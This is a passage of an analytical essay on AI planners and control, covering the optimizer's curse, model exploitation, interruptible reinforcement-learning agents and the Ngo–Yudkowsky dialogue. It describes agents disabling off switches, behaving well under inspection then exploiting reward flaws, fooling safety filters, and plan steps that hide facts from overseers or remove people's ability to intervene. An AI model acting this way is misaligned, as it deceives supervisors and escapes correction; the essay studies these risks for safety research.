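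A more mathematical objection to Barak and Edelman is that the strongest limits on prediction in chaos theory apply to systems that stay within fixed bounds. Such a system settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where it started. Wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time and don't seem close to any bound, so an early advantage in either need not disappear. Barak answered that the future has a predictable part and a noisy part. He argued that a simple rule is the best guide to the predictable part and that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so in the long run the simple rule gives most of the achievable accuracy.

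Barak may well be right about prediction, but changing a trend is a different task from predicting it, and long-term power can come from being good at short-term work. If one company grows 10% a year and another 12%, after twenty years the first is 6.7 times its original size and the second 9.6 times. The second company only needed to do each year's work slightly better, without foreseeing anything about year twenty. Barak and Edelman agree that AI will be much better than people at work with short horizons.

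They answer that people will also have AI tools for short-range work, so an AI with long-term goals would have no decisive lead over them. That may be so, but it addresses only competition. A planner doesn't have to defeat people who willingly carry out its plan, so the plan can be dangerous even if the planner is no better at long-range strategy than a human with good tools.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the sceptics have to show that every such strategy would fail. The logic is correct, since diminishing returns on average don't rule out a few plans with enormous returns. But the planner must also pick out the strategy that works, before anyone tries it, from a great many that only look as if they would. How well it can do that depends on the mistakes it makes when it scores plans.

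### Blind spots

One reason to expect such mistakes is that a very capable AI will presumably have flaws, as all people and all complex programs do. Developers remove the flaws that hurt performance on the tasks they care about. They may never notice flaws that don't affect those tasks, just as Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories didn't stop him from winning at chess. On this view, an AI would be least reliable at tasks nobody trained it to do, such as conquering the world. It could try to find and fix its own flaws, but it would be using flawed judgement. For example, an AI that was almost certain the earth is flat would explain away any evidence against this.

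Sceptics add that a planner can't settle some steps in an ambitious plan by calculation, such as guessing a stranger's password from a record of their chats or, perhaps, predicting how a new mixture of proteins will behave. The planner would need experiments, which take time and which other people might notice.

Developers train AI systems in many of the abilities a plan for world conquest would need, including strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering and running organisations, so it seems wrong to assume that no AI will have studied the subject. But being good at each part doesn't guarantee good judgement about how the parts fit together, and nobody can give a planner practice at the whole plan. The need for experiments is also less of an obstacle when people carry out the plan, since they may run the experiments openly and gladly if they approve of its stated aim.

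### The optimizer's curse

Ordinary random error is enough to make a planner overrate its chosen plan, even without blind spots. Suppose the removal firm's software compares 1,000 schedules, each with a true 60% chance of working, by simulating each one twenty times and counting how often the furniture arrives by Sunday evening. A typical schedule will succeed in about twelve of its twenty simulations, but some will be lucky, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed in eighteen or more. The software will then pick the luckiest schedule and predict a success rate of at least 90%, although the true rate is 60%. The simulations are unbiased, so the whole error comes from picking the highest result.

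The option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the 2006 paper that named the effect, *The Optimizer's Curse*, gives its size for a choice among three options when the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of one unit. If the options are equally good, the chosen one looks 0.85 units better than it is, on average. If their true values are one unit apart, the overestimate is 0.54 units, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the overestimate is only 0.07 units, and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the middle case, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than first reported as the options' true values move apart.

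Searching through more plans makes the effect stronger. If 100 plans have the same true value, and the estimates again have errors with a standard deviation of one unit, searching gains nothing, but the winner will look about 2.5 units better than it is on average. If the errors are normally distributed, that is the average of the largest of 100 such errors.

Now suppose that the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of one unit around an average of zero. Together, the real differences and the errors give the estimates a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. The winner's estimate will average 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Half of the variance comes from real differences, so the winner's true value will on average be half its estimate, or about 1.8. The table shows the results for larger searches and for a worse predictor.

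| Plans compared | Typical error | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

The winner of the search through 100 plans falls 1.8 units short of its predicted value, so anyone who relies on the planner's prediction will overstate the danger. But the plan is still worth 1.8 units, which is better than about 96% of the plans in the search, and larger searches find better ones. If harm depends on success, this overrating justifies discounting the estimate, but it doesn't justify treating an optimized plan as no more effective than a random one. Poor prediction matters much more, because when errors are three times as large as the real differences between plans, a search through 10,000 plans finds a worse plan than a good predictor finds among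 100.

### Discounting the estimates

A planner can correct for the curse by shrinking each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind. If true values and errors are normally distributed, with variances V and E respectively, the planner should keep a fraction V / (V + E) of each plan's lead over the average. With equal variances that fraction is a half, so an estimate of 3.5 becomes 1.8, which is right on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's original paper and a similar one from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Roughly, such methods use what is known about the whole group of options to determine how far to trust each estimate.

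If every plan has the same typical error, the discount shrinks all the estimates by the same fraction. This makes them more realistic but leaves them in the same order, so the planner's choice doesn't change. The discount can change the choice when some plans are harder to predict than others. Suppose a simple plan has an estimate of 3 with a typical error of 1, and an elaborate plan has an estimate of 4 with a typical error of 2. After discounting, the simple plan is worth 1.5 and the elaborate one 0.8. A planner that handles its own uncertainty well will therefore avoid plans that depend on long chains of guesses, as it should according to the reply about unpredictable events. So the curse is most useful to sceptics when the planner doesn't know how often it is wrong.

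The correction needs good estimates of the variances, which usually come from a track record. House moves have a track record, but plans unlike anything people have tried don't, and the most ambitious plans are likely to be of this kind.

The distribution of errors also matters. When errors are normally distributed, very large mistakes are so rare that an extremely high estimate must owe a good deal to real merit. Large mistakes are less rare when errors are *heavy-tailed*. Suppose the true values are distributed as before, but the errors follow a standard heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with two degrees of freedom. Doubling the size of a large error then makes it only about eight times rarer. A plan with an estimate of 3 is worth about 0.9 on average. The average falls to about 0.6 at an estimate of 5 and to only 0.15 at 20, because an error of 20 units is far more likely than a plan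 truly worth even 10. Applying the usual rule and halving the estimate of 20 would still overrate the plan by almost ten units on average.

A planner that took all this into account could choose a plan estimated at about 3 and ignore those with spectacular estimates. But it could never expect more than about 0.9 from any plan, however many it compared, whereas with normal errors a search through a million plans finds one worth 3.4. This is one of the stronger results for the sceptics, because the limit applies even to a planner that fully allows for the errors in its estimates. The result assumes that the true values are not heavy-tailed as well. If a few plans are hundreds of times better than the rest, as may be true of business ideas or inventions, a spectacular estimate is sometimes correct, and searching through more plans continues to find better ones.

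### Searches that find the model's mistakes

Large errors often come from gaps in the planner's model of the world. Suppose the removal software's map lists a muddy farm track as a fast main road. Software that chose routes at random would hardly ever use the track, but a search for the quickest route will use it whenever it lies roughly in the right direction, because the mistake makes the route look quick. Researchers who build AI systems that plan inside a learned model of their surroundings call this *model exploitation*. Even if the model is accurate on nearly everything it was trained on, the search will still favour plans that look good because of the model's errors.

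Common defences include training several models and penalising plans on which they disagree, simulating only a short way ahead, and checking against reality before going on. Comparing models works only when they make different mistakes, and models that learned from the same data will all repeat its errors. Checking against reality is a form of feedback and has the same limits as other feedback.

Barak and Edelman acknowledge a version of the problem in short-range work. An AI that designs bridges to pass a set of tests might learn to satisfy the tests at the expense of what they are meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They think *regularization*, a set of techniques that discourage extreme or overcomplicated solutions, can probably deal with this. That is plausible for bridges, which engineers know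 how to test before anyone drives over them, but less reassuring for a plan that people can judge only by carrying it out.

When a search exploits a model's mistakes, the plan it chooses is less likely to work, which supports the sceptics, but the plan can still do harm. The van that goes down the track may get stuck and block a farmer's gate, which no simulation will have predicted. If the designers try to make plans safe by subtracting predicted harm from the score, the search will also favour plans whose harm the model underestimates, just as it favours plans whose benefits the model exaggerates. Suppose 100 plans have identical benefits and identical harms, and the planner estimates each benefit and harm with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is one unit. On average, the winning plan's score will be about 3.5 units too high, because the planner overstates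 its benefit by about 1.8 units and understates its harm by about the same amount.

### Precautions against the wrong dangers

Soares argued that a plan that succeeds whatever obstacles come up must include ways of dealing with them. But a planner can only prepare for the obstacles in its model, and preparing very thoroughly for those can leave a plan more exposed to others. Carlson and Doyle studied this trade-off in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, using a simple model of a forest. They placed trees on a 32-by-32 grid and let a spark land on one square. If the spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The aim is to maximize the average number of trees left after one spark.

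Planting at random works badly once the forest is dense, because nearly all the trees join into one mass that a single spark can burn. Carlson and Doyle instead had a program add trees one at a time, each in the place that most improved the expected result, given where sparks were likely to land. The program left empty squares that acted as firebreaks, mostly where sparks were common, with big unbroken stands of trees where they were rare. On average, it kept more than 90% of the grid covered in unburnt trees.

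The design works very well against the sparks it was made for but badly against others. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire through, whereas moving one tree in a random forest makes hardly any difference. Carlson and Doyle call this *highly optimized tolerance* and see the same combination of strength and weakness in power grids, computer networks and living things. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of an organism that copes with large changes in its environment but dies when a microscopic pathogen damages the system that lets it cope.

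The trade-off is easy to calculate for a smaller forest. Suppose 99% of sparks land in the western half, and firebreaks can divide the forest into eleven blocks. The best layout for those sparks has ten blocks in the west, each covering 5% of the forest, and leaves the east as one block covering 50%. The expected loss is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 5.5% of the forest. If sparks instead land equally often in both halves, the expected loss rises to 27.5%. With eleven equal blocks, it would be 9.1% in either case.

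A compromise layout, with eight blocks in the west and three in the east, loses about 6.4% if the forecast is right and 11.5% if the sparks land evenly. Compared with the layout tuned for the expected sparks, it loses less than one percentage point more if the forecast is right and avoids most of the damage if the sparks land evenly. A planner that gave even a 10% chance to the sparks landing evenly would prefer the compromise. Carlson and Doyle say that engineers commonly do something similar by backing off a little from the design with the highest yield.

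The forest model shows that optimizing against expected disturbances doesn't by itself make a plan robust. Optimized plans aren't necessarily fragile, though, because a planner that takes its own ignorance seriously can protect against a broader range of disturbances. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system, and plans differ from forests because people can react while a plan is under way. People's ability to react also has limits. Motorway drivers constantly watch and adjust to one another, but one accident that blocks the lanes can still bring traffic to a halt.

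The people who carry out a plan can also disrupt it. A schedule with no spare time may fail when a porter goes home, if the planner didn't allow for that.

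## What the planner assumes about the people who carry out its plan

How the software scores schedules determines whether the removal firm's schedule allows for a porter who goes home. The software could score each schedule as if porters always follow it, or it could predict what they will do. It could also ignore results and favour schedules that the firm's manager likes. These scoring rules can pick different plans from the same list, and they differ in whether steps aimed at the porters can raise a plan's score.

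### Three scoring rules

Write V for the value of the outcome and E for an expected value, meaning the average over everything the planner thinks might happen. The bar in the formulas below means "given that". A plan p then has three possible scores:

- An *execution-blind* planner uses E[V | executors do exactly what p says].
- An *execution-aware* planner uses E[V | real executors receive p], so refusals, changes and mistakes all count.
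- An *approval-selected* plan is the one with the highest E[rating | people read p]. Nothing that happens after the rating affects the score.

Suppose that a completed plan is worth 1 and an incomplete one is worth nothing. Plan A has ten steps, and the executors accept each one with probability 0.9. Plan B first tries to secure their cooperation, perhaps by offering the porters a bonus for signing up for the whole weekend. This works with probability 0.8, and if it fails, the plan ends. If it works, the executors accept each of the ten steps with probability 0.99.

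An execution-blind planner assumes people will accept the plan's steps, so it scores A at 1.0. It scores B at only 0.8, because B tells someone to make an offer that the porters may turn down, so it picks A. An execution-aware planner scores A at 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and B at 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72, so it picks B. It can do this without having a goal of controlling porters, because refusals lower the score just as punctures would.

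The longer the plan, the more an execution-aware planner gains from securing cooperation. With only two steps, A would succeed 81% of the time and B 78%. With fifty steps, A would succeed 0.5% of the time and B 48%. In the ten-step case, B would remain the better choice even if the opening offer failed 60% of the time.

The gain from managing executors also depends on how much they would resist. If they accepted each step of A with probability 0.995, A would succeed 95% of the time, and managing them better could add at most five percentage points. The planner therefore has the strongest incentive to manage people when they would resist its plan. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgement to stop harmful plans, because those are the plans where the planner gains most from managing people.

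Like fragility, blindness to execution makes a planner safer by making it less useful. If a completed plan does 100 units of harm and an unfinished one does none, expected harm is 35 units under A and 72 under B. But if the plan is harmless, customers of the execution-blind planner get a 35% chance of success when they could have had 72%, and the planner forecast 100%, so they will want software that takes the porters into account.

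Selecting by approval can favor a different plan from either of the other rules. Plan C, for example, could be a polished document that every porter follows exactly but that gets the furniture there only one time in ten. It scores 0.1 under both of the other rules. If readers rate C at nine out of ten, A at seven, and B at five because the bonus looks like a bribe, the approval rule selects C.

An execution-blind planner ignores only the reactions of the people who carry out its plan, so it can still produce plans that act against other people. The landlord carries out no steps, so the software predicts his behaviour like any other fact about the world. Suppose he blocks the move 30% of the time if he hears about it on Monday, but only 5% of the time if he hears once the van is outside. The planner scores early notice at 0.70 and late notice at 0.95, so it chooses late notice. It would treat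 an accountant who could freeze the payment or an inspector who could stop the van the same way, so its blindness does not protect people whose job is to supervise the plan from outside.

An execution-aware planner can choose a gentler plan because people might refuse to carry out a harsher one. If the porters refuse to ambush the landlord 40% of the time, and a refusal ends the move, the planner scores the ambush at 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 and gives early notice instead. This works only while the planner can't easily prevent refusals. If it can keep the porters from learning what the landlord knows, the ambush scores 0.95 again.

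### Learning algorithms that ignore overrides

Researchers have studied a similar problem in *reinforcement learning*, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent's *policy* specifies what it does in every situation, so the policy is a closed-loop plan. A supervisor who replaces one of the agent's actions corresponds to a porter who departs from the schedule.

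*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A more capable agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

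An agent is *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. It also shouldn't learn to seek interruptions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that shuts itself down is fairly safe, but such an agent does no useful work.

An example shows why simply maximizing reward fails this test. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.9 every time, or an action with a reward of 1 that leads to a place where a supervisor may force it to accept 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the second route yields a total of 2, and repeating the safe action yields 1.8. If the supervisor steps in at least half the time, the second route yields at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account avoids the place where they happen.

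Whether an agent learns this avoidance can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next. To calculate that second value, Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, even if the agent doesn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action actually taken. When a supervisor steps in, that action is the supervisor's, so Sarsa learns lower values for places where interruptions happen and Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if it updates using the action its own policy would have picked. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls their paper groundbreaking and describes its remedy roughly as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the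 reward it expected.

They also proved a weaker version for an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offered it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. But all their results concern learning in the long run, with interruptions rare enough at first that the agent can still explore. The results also assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, which most people who worry about optimized plans don't expect. They left open whether algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without estimating the value of each action, can easily have the same property.

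### Algorithms that adapt to their supervisor

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalized this to any change between the action a policy selects and the action that happens. They extended the usual model with a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the policy and the situation. The function can represent a supervisor's veto, a faulty motor or a safety filter. It can depend on the whole policy, as it does when a supervisor tests an agent before letting it act.

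An agent can adapt to such changes in two ways. It can steer towards situations where supervision is weaker, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it can shape its policy so that the supervisor doesn't intervene, for instance by looking harmless when inspected.

Their main experiment allowed for both. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and in reality, with a 10% chance of landing in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and it reached the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from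 the numbers above.

| Policy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and "Virtual" Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| "Empirical" Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

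"Virtual" Sarsa updates on the action the agent selected, while "Empirical" Sarsa updates on the action that happened. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get more total reward.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are execution-blind, so they keep choosing actions that the supervisor vetoes. Empirical Sarsa is partly execution-aware. It accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the action it is choosing now, so it avoids the supervised setting but doesn't learn to pass the supervisor's test. Evolution strategies are fully execution-aware, and they learn to behave well while the supervisor is checking and to exploit the flaw in the reward afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms that get the least reward may be the most desirable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

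This is the clearest demonstration in the dispute that protective behaviour can come from the scoring rule alone, because nobody gave evolution strategies a goal of deceiving supervisors. Langlois and Everitt mention a similar, earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to fool the filter that was supposed to block its bad actions.

Ignoring overrides has another drawback besides lost reward. In another test, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions replace 90% of its choices. In a third, a supervisor may freeze the agent unless it first disables its off switch. The algorithms that ignored overrides left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those that accounted for overrides avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Similarly, a planner that ignored everything executors do differently would ignore their mistakes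 along with their refusals, and would schedule porters as if they never got tired.

As a partial solution, Langlois and Everitt describe choosing which interventions the agent treats as overrides and which it treats as facts about the world. Even a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky if it learns from the action it *chose* and what followed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about safety filters that swap unsafe actions for safe ones. The swap changes the environment the agent learns from, so an unsafe action leads wherever its replacement leads.

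For written plans, this suggests that what the software learns depends heavily on which records the firm keeps. If the removal firm trains its software on printed schedules and arrival times, the data will reflect every refusal and mistake, and the software will become execution-aware whether or not anyone intended it. If the firm instead records what the porters actually did and trains on that, the software learns which actions get furniture delivered and much less about disobedience. A firm could in principle correct the records for refusals and leave the mistakes in, but somebody would have to label the reason for each deviation from the schedule, and a porter who claims a bad back may really be refusing.

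It is unclear how far these results carry over to large AI systems. The convergence proofs apply to programs that store a separate number for every action in every situation and keep trying every action indefinitely, and the test worlds are tiny. Empirical Sarsa sometimes has no stable policy to settle on. Most importantly, Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy directly, behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left this for future work. Orseau and Armstrong had left the question open for the same family of algorithms five years earlier. Relatives of REINFORCE are commonly used to train language models with reinforcement learning.

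### Later work on interruption

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which an agent can switch itself off, rewire its own reward to a high constant, and reach some catastrophic states that the reward wrongly counts as good. It concludes that no single reward function, maximized over time, can meet all five standard conditions for a *corrigible* agent (one that accepts correction) across all such problems. This is consistent with the earlier findings, in which Q-learning left the off switch alone because it failed to maximize the reward it actually received.

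More recent work gives engineers a reason to make systems more aware of overrides. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones whose navigation software has a memory. When a pilot or safety system temporarily takes over, that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the software didn't choose, and the drone is more likely to crash after the software regains control. The best of three designs that gave the software information about the interruption cut these later collisions by 74%, without reducing performance when there was no interruption. Knowing that an override has happened isn't the same as predicting the next one, but a developer who supplies this information for good safety reasons also supplies some of the data needed to predict overrides.

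*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. People who carry out a written plan already serve as such a mechanism, since the planning software can't stop a porter from putting down a sofa. But if the software scores plans by what the porter will do, it can still influence his decision through what it writes.

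### Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations

In the 2021 dialogue, Ngo tried to describe a planner that wouldn't be trying to affect anyone. It takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. Someone then gives it a hypothetical situation. The plan would achieve the goal if someone carried it out in that situation, but Ngo thought this planner was different from a system that directly tries to achieve goals in its actual situation.

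A user might be able to get execution-blind scores from a planner like this by describing a world just like ours except that obedient robots do all the work, and asking for the best plan in that world. Steps for winning over the robots would add nothing to the score.

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea is coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection favored people who spread their genes without making that their explicit aim. Similarly, a system trained on hypothetical problems might end up caring about more than hypothetical problems. He also pointed out that an output that would kill or corrupt its operators in the hypothetical situation might do the same to the real ones. If someone enters the actual world as the hypothetical situation, the planner becomes the dangerous kind without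 any internal change.

How dangerous a hypothetical planner becomes depends on what the user enters. A useful plan for a house move requires an accurate description of the landlord, so the plan can still catch him off guard. The porters don't have to be described accurately. If the user enters robots in their place, managing the porters no longer improves the plan, but the result is a plan like A, which real porters will probably abandon.

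Ngo then suggested that a plan could have a part that cooperates with the people carrying it out and a part that works against them. He didn't think the parts were separable or different in kind, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good. He replied that the line between the parts is sharp in our description of the AI but not in the AI itself. For a machine that outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips, he said, making paperclips and deceiving the people next to it are both just outputs that lead to paperclips.

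Ngo asked whether developers could get a system that does research beyond human ability to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought.

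Yudkowsky seems right that the share of time a search spends on ways to manage the executors is a poor measure of safety. A search that covers a million plans and spends 1% of its effort this way still considers ten thousand plans for managing them. Whether it chooses one depends on how it scores plans. An execution-blind rule gives a plan no credit for its effect on the executors' willingness, but under an execution-aware rule, one good idea for managing them may be enough to get a plan chosen.

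Ngo came close to this later in the conversation when he proposed measuring how much extra reward a nanoengineering system gets from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't get nuclear power because nuclear power plants helped their ancestors reproduce. Evolution rewarded chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same genes later enabled humans to build reactors. This is a good reason to expect an AI to have abilities that nobody rewarded, but a weaker reason to expect its plans to use them, because something in the selection of plans still has to favour that. Yudkowsky's doubt about training partly addresses this, since a trained system may be selecting plans by something other than the score its designers wrote down.

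### People as "executing hardware"

Commenters on the dialogue made a similar argument in more concrete terms. One found Yudkowsky's "outer shell command" remark shallow, since a loaded gun is also one trigger pull from killing someone, and asked how the failure would actually happen. Another replied that separating planning from execution only makes humans part of the "initial plan executing hardware", much like robot arms or protein factories. If the AI models people well enough, passing plans to them is not much different from passing plans to robots.

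The first commenter offered a test case in which someone asks an AI for a plan to maximize paperclips. The plan's first step is to convince the operator that paperclips are the best thing ever, using an argument included in the plan. The operator stops reading and doesn't press "execute".

The second commenter thought no competent AI would produce that plan. If the argument works on people who read it, the operator will keep reading, and if it doesn't, the AI can predict that and won't propose it. Only an AI that is terrible at modelling people but good at planning in a world full of them could produce the plan, and the commenter considered that a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

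This argument is strong for execution-aware planners, but it assumes that the planner is one. The first commenter pointed out that "plans which lead to lots of paperclips if implemented" and "plans which lead to lots of paperclips if shown to humans" are different criteria. A system that searches for the first kind of plan could understand people well and still print the clumsy manipulation, because it never evaluates the effect of printing it. Q-learning similarly kept trying to exploit the flaw even though it was caught every time.

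The second commenter then made what seems the best point on that side, that the difference will not last long because people who see a planner trying to manipulate them will correct it. Each correction selects for plans that people don't object to, so after enough corrections, a planner that started out execution-blind will produce such plans.

However, that process first leads to approval-selected plans, which are not necessarily execution-aware. Correcting visible manipulation removes the plans that readers recognise as manipulative, but leaves undetected manipulation along with the honest plans. Another participant said this creates a dilemma for anyone training a planner. Rewarding plans that sound effective, however unpleasant they are, produces unpleasant plans, while rewarding only plans that look nice enough to carry out encourages plans that manipulate the reader.

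The first commenter suggested that the planner could stay uncertain about whether its training signal measures what people approve of or what they really want, and look for plans that score well on both. Or it could predict whether reading a plan will make the operator judge later plans more favorably, and treat such a change as a sign of manipulation. The second remedy would also flag a plan that is simply good, since good advice makes people trust the adviser more.

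### Plans chosen because people like them

Some sceptics think that approval will mostly select plans that do nothing. In a separate forum discussion, one commenter argued that the easiest strategy to write is one that convinces people it will achieve their goal. It is harder to write one that really achieves it, and hardest to write one that achieves a different goal while people believe it serves theirs. The commenter concluded that asking an AI for strategies is far more likely to be useless than dangerous, and didn't expect it to help.

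Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found a simple version of this in a simulated lander. A supervisor stops the craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that trains only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, which satisfies the supervisor but never lands the craft. A supervisor who objects to every departure from the best action rules out all but the best behaviour, but one who objects only to a single bad move leaves many behaviours available, most of which may be useless. The method they propose, which did land the craft, starts from a policy that already contains some information about the task and uses the objections to adjust it.

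Another participant asked why an AI that could write either kind of plan would prefer the useless one. The sceptic agreed that it would prefer a plan that worked, and one that served its own goals if it could get away with that. The sceptic said nobody knows how much more capable an AI has to be to disguise such a plan than to write it openly. But under a pure approval rule, the planner doesn't need to prefer either kind. A useless plan and a disguised one score the same if they convince people equally well, so the outcome depends on how common each kind is.

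The sceptic's conclusion then holds as long as approval is the only test. Suppose 1,011 plans share the top rating. A thousand of them are useless, ten work, and one works but also causes some hidden harm. A random pick is useless about 99% of the time and harmful about 0.1% of the time. But people who pay for plans will soon start checking whether they work. If they try out all the plans and discard the useless ones, eleven are left, and the chance of picking the harmful one rises to about 9%.

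Yudkowsky argued in the dialogue that even under a pure approval rule, the planner still searches for plans that lead to a particular outcome, which is now someone pressing an "approve" button. The planner therefore has to predict the people who read the plan, even if it predicts nothing about the people who carry it out.

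## Steps a plan can include to secure its own execution

A planner whose score depends on what people do can raise that score by changing what they do, for example by offering the porters a bonus for the whole weekend, as in plan B. A *robustness step* is a part of a plan that makes the rest more likely to be carried out or to succeed. Competent managers and kidnappers both include many such steps in their plans, so it matters which ones a search adds.

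### What robustness steps do

Robustness steps fall into roughly five groups, and all of them have respectable uses.

| What the step does | In the house move | Ordinary use | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps spare resources and fallback branches | A second van on call and a day in hand | Reserves, insurance, backups | The plan takes what other people need |
| Consults people honestly and offers fair incentives | Asking the landlord which day suits him; extra pay for Sunday work | Contracts, notice periods, wages | People give up control that they can't get back |
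| Divides the work so that no executor sees the whole | One porter packs, another drives, and neither deals with the landlord | Almost every large organisation | Nobody knows enough to object |
| Makes early steps irreversible | Ending the old lease before loading the van | Deposits, foundations | By the time anyone objects, stopping is worse than going on |
| Removes people's ability to intervene | Telling the landlord only when the van is outside | Locked cockpit doors, child-proof caps | Nobody can stop a plan that turns out to be harmful |

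Hiring one or two spare vans in case of a breakdown is no threat to anyone. A planner with no budget limit might hire every van in the county for the same reason, and then nobody else could hire one to move house that weekend.

Honest consultation is the safest way to win cooperation because it gives people the information they need to object, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, that people might willingly give capable AI systems a lot of power because the systems are useful. Their example is a military that gives AI control of its drones. Everyone involved could agree to that and later find that they can't reverse it.

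Dividing the work is harder to judge, because a well-run move and an ambush may both involve it. Suppose a plan's harm is visible only to someone who knows about two particular steps out of ten. A porter who does all ten will know about both. If five porters do two steps each and the firm assigns them at random, the chance that one porter gets both is only one in nine. A planner that counts objections as failures can cut that chance to zero by giving the two steps to different porters, and the resulting rota will look ordinary.

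Irreversible steps can help secure a plan's execution even when the people carrying it out know everything about it. Suppose the ambush will cause the landlord £200 of trouble, while calling off the move on Sunday would cost the family £2,000 because their old lease has ended. A porter who would have refused on Monday may sincerely decide on Sunday that carrying on does less harm, and he may be right.

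Two questions help identify the dangerous steps. Would the step still work if everyone it affects knew about it and the reason for it? And could those people still stop the plan afterwards? For a spare van, the answer to both is yes. The ambush works only if the landlord doesn't know about it. Locking the porters in the depot would work even if they knew about it, but they could no longer stop the plan. These questions don't settle every case, since a locked cockpit door also keeps passengers from intervening, and they are glad to have it.

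A score that measures only success doesn't reflect any of this. Suppose the move fails if the motorway closes or a porter walks out, and each has a 10% chance of happening. The move then succeeds 81% of the time. Setting off a day early removes the first risk, and confiscating the porters' car keys removes the second, if that reliably keeps them at work. Either step alone raises the figure to 90%, so they are worth the same to the planner. The score is also the same whether a porter would leave because he has a sore back or because he has noticed that the furniture is stolen.

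### Why a search might find the dangerous steps

Yudkowsky came to think about selection in this way partly through an unpublished time-travel story he wrote in 2002 or 2003. In the story, history has to be consistent, so the events that follow from a traveller's arrival in the past must lead him to go back and set off those same events. As a result, the people who built the time machine die, though nobody plots against them. If they had lived, they wouldn't have let the traveller go back, or wouldn't have kept the loop open for so long, and history would not have been consistent.

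In Ngo and Yudkowsky's dialogue, Yudkowsky says he already had two examples of powerful optimization, human intelligence and evolution, but the general idea became clear to him only with a third, the time machine. He therefore suggested picturing a paperclip-making AI as a time machine rather than a mind. He argued that whether killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on the machine's psychology.

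The story illustrates well how selecting for an outcome can remove people without any malice. It can't show how often this would happen, because its author chose the history. A consistent history in which the builders change their minds, or sleep through the departure, would also close the loop. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the premise that these gentler histories are rarer or less reliable.

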